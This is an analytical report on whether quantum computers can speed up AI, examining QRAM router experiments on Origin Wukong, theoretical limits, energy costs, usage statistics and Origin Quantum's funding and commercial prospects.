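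Researchers have proved that quantum computers outperform conventional ones on a few learning tasks. In 2021, Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme based a classification problem on discrete logarithms, which also underlie some encryption. A quantum computer can learn to classify the data almost perfectly, while a conventional program can do little better than guess unless someone finds a fast conventional way to compute discrete logarithms. But the researchers designed the data to show this advantage, and there is no known reason to expect such a pattern in photographs or text.

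*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (April 2026) proves a theorem that applies much more widely. It covers large-scale classification and dimension reduction, which means summarising data with many features in a few numbers. The quantum computer processes random samples as they arrive, so it never stores the whole dataset, and its size grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem size. Any conventional machine that predicts equally well must be exponentially larger, even with unlimited time.

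The advantage is in the size of the machine. Conventional machines below the required size also need far more samples and time, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a speedup over one with enough memory, and data centres have a lot of memory. The number of qubits needed, a power of the logarithm of the problem size, can also be large. For a problem of size one trillion, the logarithm to base 2 is about 40, but its cube is 64,000, and these would have to be reliable qubits. Still, this is the best theoretical reason to expect that quantum computers will be useful for ordinary data, because it doesn't assume that someone has already loaded the data.

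Many other quantum algorithms offer only a quadratic speedup, which turns *N* steps into about √*N*. Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, cite an estimate by Google's quantum team that this won't be enough in the near term, because each quantum step is slow. Suppose an error-corrected machine performs 100,000 steps a second and competes with a thousand AI processors that each perform 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Both would take about three years to finish a job that needs 10²⁶ conventional operations, and the quantum machine would be faster only on larger jobs.

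### Getting the data in

HHL's short running time excludes the time needed to load *b* into the machine. Loading *N* arbitrary numbers into amplitudes normally takes on the order of *N* gates. A million numbers need about a million gates, so loading them takes as long as the conventional calculation HHL was meant to outpace.

Some tasks avoid this problem. The numbers may follow a short formula that a circuit can compute, or the data may already be quantum states, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues on the 180-qubit machine. For stored text and images, many proposals instead rely on quantum random access memory (QRAM), which looks up many items in superposition:

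Σ αᵢ|i⟩|0⟩ → Σ αᵢ|i⟩|xᵢ⟩.

Here *i* is an address and xᵢ is the bit stored there. If four memory cells hold 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the address qubits are in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, the lookup gives (|00⟩|0⟩ + |11⟩|1⟩)/√2. This single state contains both the first and last bits, but measuring it would return only one of them, so the algorithm has to process the state further before measuring it.

The leading design is the bucket brigade. *Error-Corrected QRAM Queries with One-Fault-Tolerant CSWAP Gates* (2026) describes it as a binary tree of routers, each of which can wait, send a qubit left, or send it right. To look up address 10, the machine sends in the first address qubit, a 1, which stays in the top router and sets it to "right". The second address qubit, a 0, passes through to the router below on the right and sets it to "left". A third qubit, the bus, then goes right and left to the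 third cell, picks up the bit and returns. Finally, the address qubits leave the tree in reverse order, because otherwise the routers would stay entangled with the answer and spoil the later steps of the algorithm. If the address is a superposition, the bus travels down several paths in superposition.

A tree for *N* cells has log₂ *N* layers and *N* − 1 routers. With a million cells, a lookup passes through only about 20 layers, but the machine needs about a million routers.

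### The routing test on Origin Wukong

In September 2026, Chinese media reported that Origin Quantum, USTC and a Hefei AI institute had built such routers on the 72-qubit chip. China Science Daily's *为量子随机存取存储器架设“快速路”* (2026) describes the result as a fast road for data that effectively solves the problem of scaling QRAM. It reports that the paper appeared in *Physical Review X* on 25 August. A preprint, *Demonstrating Coherent Quantum Routers for Bucket-Brigade Quantum Random Access Memory*, had been available since June 2025.

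Each router consists of an input qubit, two path qubits and an address unit. The address unit is a transmon like the others, but the team used three of its energy levels (0, 1 and 2). The router directs the input with two controlled swaps. One exchanges the input with the first path qubit only if the address is at level 0, and the other exchanges it with the second path qubit only if the address is at level 2.

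A controlled swap normally takes many gates, but the team used the extra level to reduce the number. If the input holds one quantum of energy, the path qubit holds none, and the address is at level 2, the first gate moves a quantum from the address into the path qubit. The second moves the input's quantum into the address. The address is then back at level 2, and the path qubit holds a quantum. A third gate makes the swap work in both directions. If the address is at level 0, the swap does not happen. A complete router needs six two-qubit gates instead of 16, and 12 steps instead of 30.

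The address should never end up at level 1, so the team measured it after every run and discarded the runs where it did. This catches many errors without extra qubits, but the discarded runs still take time.

| Measurement | One router | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer efficiency | 98% | 93% |
| Access fidelity, flagged runs discarded | 94.8% | 82.4% |
| Access fidelity, without error detection (preprint) | 87.48% | 81.90% |

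The figures in the first two rows come from People's Daily Online's *China achieves 98% transmission efficiency in single quantum router breakthrough* (2026). The preprint gives 95.74% instead of 94.8% for one router. It describes 95.74% as the highest value, and the press reports mention three separate routers, so 94.8% is probably their average.

The headline figure of 98% comes from the measurement that is easiest to score well on. It shows that at most about 2% of the excitation stayed in the input qubit, but not that the rest reached the right place with its phase intact. The 93% for two layers matches the average of two of the four outputs, which reached 93.96% and 92.51%. Including the other two, which reached 92.23% and 88.38%, would lower the average to 91.8%. The preprint attributes the weakest result mainly to one qubit with short coherence times.

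The access fidelities come from a harder test, in which the team sent an excitation through the routers and back under random addresses, including superpositions, and compared the measured probabilities with the ideal ones. These probabilities contain little information about phase, but a separate test of one router did check it. The fidelity in that test was 95.66% for a definite address and 93.36% for a superposition.

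Two layers are enough to address four memory cells. In the random tests, however, the team set the address in each router directly. A full QRAM would have to send the address down the tree, fetch a stored bit and then unload everything. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental realization of the bucket-brigade quantum random access memory*, carried out that whole cycle on a different superconducting chip at Zhejiang University. With four cells, their average fidelity was 69.4% for a single address and 59.5% for a superposition of all four. Discarding runs with visible errors raised these to 80.0% and 75.0%. With eight cells, the best fidelity was 60.4%. Fidelity was this low even though their two-qubit gates were far better than Wukong's, with a median fidelity of 99.7% compared with an average of about 97%, which suggests how much harder the full task is. The work later appeared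 in *Nature Physics*, and The Quantum Insider's *Chinese Scientists Demonstrate Quantum Random Access Memory Architecture* (2026) describes it as a proof of concept.

### How the errors grow with size

The number of routers doubles with each new layer, but the total error should grow much more slowly because an error in a branch that the lookup doesn't use mostly stays there. Shen and colleagues tested this by adding errors to single routers in the third layer of their tree. Fidelity fell about 12 times as fast when the router was on the path in use as when it was on one of the other three paths. Errors in the farthest branch had no measurable effect.

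On Wukong, the error grew from 5.2% with one layer to 17.6% with two, about 3.4 times as much. Two points can't establish a trend, but if the same pattern continued, fidelity would fall to about 66% with three layers and 50% with four.

The chip has no room for much more. Every router adds three qubits to the tree, so a complete tree with *L* layers needs

3(2ᴸ − 1) + 1

qubits. That is 10 for two layers, 46 for four and 94 for five. The preprint includes a five-layer layout for a defect-free version of the 72-qubit chip, but by this count it can't be a complete tree. Four layers, or 16 cells, would be the limit, and the real chip has faulty qubits.

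A language model would need a much larger QRAM. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Hefei fine-tuning experiment turns each piece of text into a list of 3,584 numbers. A QRAM for that list would need 12 layers and about 12,000 qubits, even if it fetched the numbers one bit at a time. A single query matrix in the model has 12.8 million weights, which would require 24 layers and about 50 million qubits.

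The hardware would also need better gates. Shen and colleagues simulated trees with two to nine layers and found that, for a given fidelity, the tolerable gate error scales as the number of layers to the power of −2.7. Going from three layers to 20 would then require gates with about 160 times fewer errors, or roughly 0.002% instead of the 0.3% on their chip. This extrapolates well beyond the simulated trees, but the tolerable error falls much more slowly than it would under an exponential decline, and error correction could plausibly reach such rates. The cost of so much error-corrected hardware would remain a problem.

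### What a lookup costs

A QRAM can be fast and still waste resources. On Wukong, the control electronics must send pulses to every router. Each router needs six two-qubit gates, so three routers need 18 gates and a tree with a million memory cells needs about 6 million. Running the gates in parallel makes the lookup faster but doesn't reduce their number or the energy they use. Jaques and Rattew call such a memory active. If the resources used per lookup are proportional to the number of cells, *N*, algorithms like HHL have at most a constant-factor advantage on stored data.

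*From Bits to Qubits* (2026), a review of data-loading methods, proposes counting the opportunity cost, meaning the conventional computing that the same resources could have provided. By this measure, a million-cell lookup is compared with a conventional machine performing millions of operations on the same data, which may be enough to finish the job.

*Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (2025) replies that ordinary computer memory is also active in the strict sense, but programmers disregard the energy used by lookups because the processor usually uses far more. Error-corrected quantum processors will probably need so much energy that a well-designed QRAM might also account for only a small share of the total. This argument is reasonable for memories of moderate size, but weaker for a QRAM made of error-corrected qubits, because conventional electronics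 must constantly manage every qubit. A passive design, in which signals are routed without a pulse at each router, would solve the problem. Wukong's routers don't work that way, so the shorter circuit reduces the energy used per router but doesn't change how the total grows with *N*.

### Getting the answer out

A quantum computer that has solved a million equations holds the solution as amplitudes, and each measurement returns only 20 bits. Reading out all million numbers would take at least a million measurements, and usually many more, which would cancel the speedup. The algorithm helps only if the user wants a few averages from the solution.

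Measuring even one average to an accuracy of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 shots, and an accuracy of 0.001 takes on the order of a million. If a shot lasts 100 microseconds, including readout and reset, 10,000 shots take a second. An AI processor performs about 10¹⁵ operations in that time.

Training makes this worse, because finding the slope for each angle takes two extra circuits. With the mammogram classifier's 96 angles and 10,000 shots per circuit, one training example would need 1.92 million shots, or more than three minutes. An ordinary neural network calculates all its slopes together through backpropagation, which takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Backpropagation is a large part of why training with billions of weights is possible, and general quantum circuits have no equally efficient version.

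This problem has partial remedies. Training can tolerate noisy slopes, so it may need far fewer than 10,000 shots at each step. Classical shadows, a technique the April 2026 theorem relies on, uses randomised measurements to estimate many suitable averages from the same shots. Amplitude estimation reaches an accuracy of 0.01 with hundreds of repetitions instead of 10,000, but it must run them one after another in a single long circuit, and Wukong's qubits lose their phase far too soon for that.

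### Flat training landscapes

杨 et al. and Zhang et al. both list barren plateaus among the main obstacles to training quantum circuits. On a barren plateau, changing any of the circuit's angles has almost no effect on the output, so the training program can't determine how to adjust them.

A very simple circuit shows how this happens. Give each of *n* qubits one rotation by an angle θᵢ, and let the output be the average product of all their readings:

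C = cos θ₁ · cos θ₂ · … · cos θₙ.

The slope with respect to θ₁ is

−sin θ₁ · cos θ₂ · … · cos θₙ.

For random angles, each factor has an average square of ½, so the typical slope for n qubits is 2^(−n/2). This is about 0.001 for 20 qubits and 0.00000003 for 50. Distinguishing such a slope from zero takes about 2ⁿ shots. At 10,000 shots a second, measuring a single slope with 50 qubits would take more than 3,000 years. In 2018, Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that slopes shrink exponentially with the number of qubits for a broad class of random circuits. Hardware noise can shrink them further.

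The shrinking slope is easy to fix in this example by using the reading of the first qubit alone as the output. That reading equals cos θ₁, and its slope doesn't shrink as the circuit grows. But the other qubits then have no effect on the output, so a pocket calculator can compute it without the quantum computer.

Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that something similar happens much more widely. The usual ways to avoid plateaus are to use shallow circuits, measure only a few qubits, or build a great deal of symmetry into the circuit. All of them confine the calculation to a small part of the exponentially large state space, so it gains little from the size that was the original attraction. A conventional computer can often simulate that small part, sometimes using data first collected from a quantum device.

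This pattern is strong, but it has not been proven for every possible circuit. Training might succeed from a good starting point even when the landscape is flat almost everywhere else, and some carefully structured circuits may be both trainable and hard to simulate. Nobody has yet shown that such a circuit helps with an ordinary AI task.

### Better conventional competitors

Some quantum speedups disappeared because conventional algorithms improved. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that was exponentially faster than any known conventional method. Two years later, Ewin Tang found a conventional algorithm that removed the exponential gap.

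Tang noticed that the quantum algorithm assumed the data was stored in a special way, and that a conventional program could also benefit from this storage. It lets a program easily pick entries at random with probabilities proportional to their squares. From the list (3, 4), for example, the program picks 4 with probability 16/25. Tables of customer preferences tend to follow a few broad patterns, so a modest number of rows and columns chosen this way is enough to make good recommendations. Tang and others soon extended the approach to more machine-learning tasks.

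These methods work best for matrices that follow a few patterns. They don't remove HHL's advantage for sparse matrices without such patterns, and the first versions were slow in practice. But because of them, a claim of quantum speedup is now convincing only if the quantum algorithm beats conventional ones with equally good access to the data.

In 2024, Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld of the quantum computing company Xanadu compared 12 popular quantum models with standard conventional ones on 160 datasets. Overall, the conventional models did better without special tuning. Removing the entanglement from a quantum model often left its results as good as before or improved them, which suggests that the quantum part was not responsible for the model's performance. The quantum models had to be small enough to simulate, so larger ones could behave differently. But Wukong's positive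 results also come from small models, which were not compared with equally well-tuned conventional ones.

### Energy

Whether quantum computers will reduce AI's electricity use depends almost entirely on how much they speed up the computation. A superconducting machine needs power mainly for its refrigerator and control electronics, and its electricity use depends more on running time than on the size of the problem. If an algorithm replaced 10²⁰ conventional operations with a few million quantum ones, it could save an enormous amount of electricity. Without such a speedup, running the refrigerator would add to AI's electricity use.

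Running language models with quantum hardware currently takes far more energy than running them on conventional servers. The Spanish team's Llama experiment took about 4 hours and 24 minutes for 83 tokens. If the IBM machine drew 25 kilowatts, the run would have used 110 kilowatt-hours, or about 1.3 kilowatt-hours per token. That is more than 200,000 times the 20 joules per token used by a one-kilowatt server producing 50 tokens a second. Some of the run was probably waiting time, when the machine could serve other users. But even if the chip was busy for only 1% of the run, it would still have used more than 2,000 times as much energy per token as the server.

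Quantum computers don't always save energy, even on tasks chosen to suit them. In 2019, Google's 53-qubit Sycamore chip took about 200 seconds to sample the outputs of random circuits, which Google estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. A team from USTC and the Shanghai AI Laboratory later did the same kind of task on graphics processors in about 17 seconds, using less energy than the quantum experiment, according to China Science Daily's *陆朝阳：量子计算不是一台“加速一切”的超级机器* (2026). Newer quantum chips have since run harder versions of this task, which has no known use in training AI.

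The press reports on Wukong's routers also mention lower computing costs. The shorter circuit uses fewer gates than other quantum routers, but the team didn't compare its energy use with that of ordinary memory.

### Lu Chaoyang and Guo Guoping

China Science Daily reported a speech given in Shanghai on 10 September 2026 by Lu Chaoyang, a leading quantum physicist and the executive dean of USTC's Shanghai institute. Lu said that the field was fiercely competitive but its machines were still rather poor, and that a quantum computer was not a "super GPU". Lu named two kinds of problem with widely accepted quantum speedups: codebreaking tasks such as factoring large numbers, and simulating quantum systems such as molecules and materials. Lu said that no accepted quantum algorithm has been proved to clearly speed up the training of large language models under practical conditions.

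Some coverage made Lu's claim sound more absolute. ChinaTechNews' *Top Chinese Physicist Cautions Against Quantum Computing Hype for AI Models* (2026), which spells the name Lu Zhaoyang, opens by saying that quantum computing offers no acceleration for such training. The headline of Caixin's *陆朝阳：量子计算暂时无法用于大模型* (2026) means that quantum computing can't be used for large models for now. Lu's own statement doesn't rule out a future algorithm or experiments like the one in Hefei, which used a quantum circuit in a language model without proving a speedup. ChinaTechNews also speculates that Chinese scientists may be playing down their progress for strategic reasons, but offers no evidence, and anyone can check Lu's claim against the published research.

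Guo Guoping is more hopeful, and in April called the fusion of quantum computing and AI a new path past the limits of conventional computing power. Both physicists could be right, since an approach can be worth exploring before it has succeeded. Guo also takes the obstacles seriously. The router preprint, on which he is a corresponding author, treats access to data as a central problem and identifies overlapping routers, interference and accumulated errors as obstacles to building larger networks.

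They disagree more clearly about what companies should promise now. Lu criticised firms that claim to have used quantum computers for drug development or finance, and warned that investor-driven hype could produce a bubble. The reports don't name any company, but Origin Quantum promotes work in both fields and is preparing to sell shares. Lu also has professional interests, having co-authored the paper on Zuchongzhi 3.0, a competing superconducting machine. On the narrow question of training language models, though, the evidence supports Lu. The promising theorems concern other tasks or need hardware that doesn't exist, and the experiments on existing hardware have not measured a speedup.

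Guo's side could change this by publishing an algorithm for a real training task and estimating the error-corrected qubits, running time and energy it would need, including every data lookup and every repeated run of the circuit. Other researchers would then have to try and fail to match the algorithm's performance with conventional methods. This could happen years before anyone builds a machine that could run the algorithm.

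It would be even more convincing if two teams fine-tuned the same language model to the same validation loss, one with a quantum computer and one with the best conventional method, and recorded the total time and electricity. The conventional team could simulate the quantum circuit or replace it with a method that needs less computation. They would need to repeat the test at several sizes, because a real quantum speedup should grow with the problem. If the simulated circuit matches the quantum computer at every size the hardware can handle, Guo's new path will have to wait for better hardware. A proof that conventional algorithms can always match quantum ones on this kind of training would be worse for Guo, because better hardware wouldn't help.

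## How much the machine is used, by whom, and who pays

A quantum computer can be heavily used without speeding up AI. Every few months, Origin Quantum and the provincial laboratory in Hefei announce running totals of Origin Wukong's use, and state media relay them. The earliest totals in the table come from *'Origin Wukong' Ushers in China's Quantum Computing Era* (吴, 洪 and 林, 2024), and the newest from *本源量子向国外高校捐赠“本源悟空”量子计算机机时* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

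| Date of report | Tasks completed | Visits | Countries and regions | Tasks a day since the last task count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | about 180,000 | over 8 million | 120 | about 2,000 |
| February 2025 | over 339,000 | over 20 million | 139 | about 500 |
| June 2025 | over 500,000 | – | – | 1,200 to 1,500 |
| April 2026 | – | 47 million | 163 | – |
| May 2026 | over 900,000 | about 50 million | over 160 | about 1,200 |
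| 15 June 2026 | over 1 million | over 49 million | 192 | too rounded to tell |
| 29 October 2026 | 1.3 million | – | 192 | about 2,200 |

The first million tasks took at most 891 days, an average of about 1,100 a day. The machine completed about 2,000 tasks a day in its first three months and about 500 a day over the next ten months. Access was free for a limited time at launch, but it isn't clear when that period ended, so either the price or fading novelty could explain the drop.

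Since June 2026 the pace of jobs has been about twice the long-run average. The 180-qubit machine that went online in May could explain the rise on its own, without the AI tools launched in April, because the October total covers the whole "Wukong series" and presumably includes that machine. The developers do not appear to have published a count of AI-related jobs, or of jobs that arrived through QPanda3 Runtime MCP. In June, two months after the AI tools were announced, the laboratory said that the machine's work had spread from basic research to fluid dynamics, biomedicine and financial technology, according to 张 (2026), in *“本源悟空”完成超100万个全球量子计算任务*, but its list did not include AI.

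### What a task might be

A task is presumably one job sent to the cloud service, but jobs vary greatly in size. The two-qubit entangling circuit with 1,000 shots would be one task, while a batch of 200 circuits could count as one task or as 200. In the 2025 language-model experiment, a single batch of data reportedly generated "hundreds of quantum tasks". If tasks in the totals are counted the same way, one research group could add thousands in an afternoon.

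The totals therefore can't show how busy the chip is. Suppose each shot takes 100 microseconds, including readout and reset. At 1,000 shots per task, 1,100 tasks would occupy the chip for less than two minutes a day. At 20,000 shots, which Liu and colleagues used for each run of their spin simulation, the same number of tasks would take about 37 minutes. Loading the circuits takes extra time, and a task with many circuits could take far longer, so the machine might be mostly idle or fully booked.

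A million tasks is a small number for machine learning. Training the 16-qubit mammogram classifier on the chip would have taken about 28 million circuits. If each task is one circuit, that is 28 times as many as the machine completed in its first 891 days.

### Visits, users and countries

Visits are an even weaker measure. The Chinese statement from June counts "remote access services" (远程访问服务), which could mean logins, page views or automatic requests. The total of 49 million is about 55,000 a day, or 49 for every completed task. A program waiting for a result has to query the cloud repeatedly to check whether the job has finished. If each query counts as a visit, one person could produce dozens of visits with one job.

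The figures for the first three months also suggest that visits have little to do with tasks. The English text by 吴 and colleagues gives about 180,000 tasks and over 8 million visits, while the Chinese text published with it gives 169,000 tasks and 5.11 million visits. If the English figures are a later count, the machine received about 260 visits for each additional task.

Some coverage reported visits as users. The Neuron's April 2026 article *Chinese 72-Qubit Origin Wukong Serves 47M Users Since 2024* reported 47 million users in 163 countries and regions. The machine had completed fewer than a million tasks by then, so at least 46 million of those users would never have run anything. The developers don't appear to have published the number of registered accounts, or of accounts that submitted at least one job in the past month, which would be natural measures of the audience.

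The country count also rose at an odd pace, from 139 to 163 in the fourteen months to April 2026 and then to 192 in the next two months. The developers may have added the new machine's visitors or changed how they count. A single visitor is enough to add a country, so there may be very little use in most of the 192.

Americans were the most active foreign visitors in early 2025, ahead of users in Russia, Japan and Canada, according to Global Times' *Global visits to China's Origin Wukong quantum computer surpass 20m* (2025). The article's headline and opening sentence credit the United States with a majority of foreign visits, but the data described later show only that it ranked first. The United States, Russia and Japan were still at the top in June 2026, as 人民網日本語版's *「本源悟空」、世界の量子計算タスク100万件超を完了* (2026) reported. These rankings count visits, so they don't show whether Americans run many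 jobs or mostly look around, or what share of the work comes from China.

### Free time, paid time and one foreign sale

Origin Quantum does not appear to publish prices for its cloud service, although it does meter use through computing credit.

Many users pay nothing. In October 2026, the company gave machine time to three universities, in Pakistan, the United Kingdom and Kazakhstan. Its marketing director, Wang Bo, said the gift would let students and young researchers abroad work on real hardware. They can also program in Origin Quantum's own language, which the company hopes will become a common research tool. The company also provides free time to dozens of Chinese universities and has educational partnerships with 113 schools, colleges and universities, according to Science and Technology Daily, so some of the 1.3 million tasks are probably coursework. Free access is a sensible way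 to win future customers, and IBM has long offered it too, but a rising task count isn't evidence that anyone is willing to pay.

The best-known paid use is a foreign order for computing time, which Origin Quantum announced in February 2025 and called the first export of China's own quantum computing power. The company did not disclose the price or name the buyer, describing it only as a "well-known enterprise" in a country with a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council. That leaves the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Global Times later dated the sale to 2025 and Science and Technology Daily to 2024, so the order may have arrived some weeks before the announcement.

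The company was still using the export in its pitch when 20 journalists from overseas Chinese-language media toured its laboratory on 11 November 2026. Wang told them that quantum computing could greatly shorten some calculations that take supercomputers years, according to 菲律賓商報's *量子计算机“云上”接单* (2026). The article describes no customer for whom Origin Wukong has done this.

### Revenue and customers

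Origin Quantum is a private company, so the public knows its accounts only in part. The best figures come from a share-transfer notice that a listed company, 宏力达, published in August 2025. 中金在线's *中国量子计算“一哥”本源量子完成近30亿融资、估值210亿* (2026) repeats them:

| Period | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 99.4 million yuan | 34.2 million yuan |
| January to March 2025 | 28.6 million yuan | 17.9 million yuan |

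Origin Quantum lost 34 fen for every yuan of revenue in 2024 and 63 fen in early 2025, though a single quarter may not be typical. These figures do not separate cloud computing from the company's sales of complete machines, control electronics, software and teaching materials, so cloud jobs may bring in a large share of its revenue or almost none.

中金在线 lists Ping An Bank, the grid operator China Southern Power Grid and the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment as having "deep" partnerships, a term that can mean anything from a large contract to a joint research paper. Banks disagree about whether the technology is worth paying for yet. According to the same article, Goldman Sachs cut back its work on quantum computing after finding existing hardware far from useful for investment, while JPMorgan keeps a team of more than 50 people on it.

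Two Chinese quantum companies that are already publicly listed earn more. QuantumCTek had revenue of 310 million yuan in 2025, and Ciqtek had 666 million. But their main products are secure-communication equipment and scientific instruments, which customers can use whether or not quantum computers become practical. Chen Jing, an analyst quoted in Global Times' *Chinese photonic quantum computing firm TuringQ kicks off IPO push*, said that large-scale industrial use of quantum computing remained limited and that the real measure of progress would be whether customers pay for it at scale.

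### The investors

Origin Quantum currently gets far more money from investors than from customers. In June 2026 it raised nearly 3 billion yuan, about 30 times its 2024 revenue. The deal valued the company at 21 billion yuan before the new investment, or roughly 210 times that revenue.

Much of the money comes from the state. Hefei's state-owned investment firm 合肥高投 invested in the company's seed round in 2017, and the university's holding company followed in 2020. The China Internet Investment Fund led a round of several hundred million yuan in 2021, and a fund run by Shenzhen Capital Group led a round of nearly a billion yuan in 2022. 中金在线 names the state arms maker 中国兵器集团 as the lead investor in 2026, with 500 million yuan. 东方财富网's *本源量子完成近30亿融资 估值210亿 刷新业内纪录* (2026) gives the same sum but attributes it to 南方工业, which it describes as part of that group. Investment vehicles of the Shandong,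 Jiangxi and Henan provincial governments and the city of Qingdao also took part.

杨 describes the round as entirely market-based. The terms may be, but a state fund can invest for reasons an ordinary customer doesn't share, such as national security or local jobs, so the price is weak evidence of commercial demand. *Origin Quantum*, an unsigned company profile from May 2026, puts the valuation in September 2025 at about 6.9 billion yuan. If that figure is right, the company's value tripled in nine months.

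The company plans to spend most of the money on its next machines and on pilot production lines for chips with thousands and eventually tens of thousands of qubits, using IBM as its benchmark, so the money is meant more for future hardware than for the cloud service of 2026. Yang (杨) also gives a fidelity of 99% for Wukong-180's two-qubit gates and for its readout, which is much more believable than the 99.90% that Quantum Computing Report listed for both.

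### The stock-market listing

Origin Quantum wants to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. In September 2025 it registered for "tutoring", a compulsory stage in which an investment bank, in this case China Securities (中信建投), prepares a company for the rules that apply to listed firms. In July 2026 Origin Quantum raised its registered capital from 30 million to 360 million yuan, according to 证券时报's *估值达210亿元，合肥量子计算独角兽，“争分夺秒”冲刺IPO*. In mid-August, China Securities Journal's *资本赋能 技术突围* (2026) said the company had completed its tutoring registration and its last private funding round, but mentioned no application to list.

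The exchange made it easier for quantum firms to list in 2026. It added "quantum" as a separate category in its rules on which industries qualify, and it extended to quantum firms a listing standard for companies that are not yet profitable. Competitors are also preparing to list. QBoson registered for pre-listing tutoring in July and TuringQ in August.

To list its shares, the company would have to publish a prospectus, which would normally break revenue down by product and describe the largest customers. Outsiders could then see how much of its income comes from cloud computing and how much from state-funded buyers.

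### Export controls and domestic parts

American export controls affect what the company can buy. In May 2024 the US Commerce Department put USTC, the source of Origin Quantum's technology, on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. In September 2024 the department introduced controls on quantum computers above certain performance levels and on some of the equipment needed to build them, including refrigerators that reach very low temperatures. American users still ranked first among the Hefei machine's foreign visitors in 2026.

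Origin Quantum was replacing foreign parts before those rules appeared. In April 2024 its engineers described a wiring module for the refrigerator that they had developed with an institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. Such a module has to carry microwave signals to the chip without distortion and let in as little heat as possible. The company also developed its own chip-design software.

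Company statements often call the machine fully independent, from the chip to the applications, but 中金在线 puts the share of technology and equipment under the company's own control at over 80%. Both claims can be true if "independent" means that Origin Quantum designed each main system itself but still buys some components or factory tools. The percentage matters less than which parts the company doesn't control, because a single unavailable amplifier or connector could delay a whole machine.

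The effort extends beyond Hefei. ChinaTechNews' *China Mobilizes New Capital and Regulations to Supercharge Quantum Computing Infrastructure* (2026) describes a new industrial centre in Shenyang, in the north-east, to help protect the supply chain from Western controls. It also reports 53 funding rounds in China's quantum sector by late June 2026, worth more than 14.68 billion yuan in total. Origin Quantum's round was about a fifth of that amount.

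### The national plan

China's plan for 2026 to 2030 makes quantum technology a national goal. According to *借力科创板政策红利 量子计算愈发“吸金”* (刘, 2026), it calls for a fault-tolerant (error-corrected) universal quantum computer and larger special-purpose machines. The plan also covers quantum communication networks and precision measurement.

Origin Wukong is not fault-tolerant, so it is a step towards the plan's target. That helps explain why state investors support a machine with few known paying users. It also fits what an unnamed employee of a leading Chinese quantum computing company told 刘, that no "killer application" had appeared and most industrial uses were still being tested.

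### Rival platforms

Other Chinese companies also sell quantum and AI computing together. In October 2026 the state-backed Xihu Yunchuang Group opened a rental platform in Hangzhou, built with PhotonicBox in under seven months. The platform combines existing Chinese quantum processors with foreign compilers and software libraries, according to ChinaTechNews' *Hangzhou Launches Hybrid Quantum-AI Computing Platform to Drive Commercial Tech Deployment* (2026). Because the operator doesn't make chips, it avoids the cost of developing hardware that soon becomes outdated, whereas Origin Quantum has to pay for every new generation itself.

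In the platform's first showcase, a team at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University used its machine-learning software to find better settings for optoelectronic devices. This is closer to everyday AI work than most of the jobs reported from Hefei. But the software is "quantum-inspired", so it may have run entirely on conventional processors. The platform rents out both quantum and conventional computing, so it can serve such customers well without using the quantum chip.

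TuringQ, the Shanghai company preparing its own listing, is a closer competitor because it builds hardware. Its machines compute with light at room temperature, so they don't need a dilution refrigerator. It offers a programming framework for quantum AI, DeepQuantum, and a cloud service that divides work between quantum processors, ordinary processors and graphics chips. 和讯网's *中科大博士放弃英国绿卡回国造光量子芯片，要IPO了* (2026) reports that TuringQ's revenue grew from 500,000 yuan in 2022 to over 10 million in 2023, and that it took orders worth more than 100 million yuan in 2025. Orders become revenue only when the company delivers, so TuringQ was probably still smaller than Origin Quantum. Investors valued it at over 7 billion yuan, a third of Origin Quantum's valuation.
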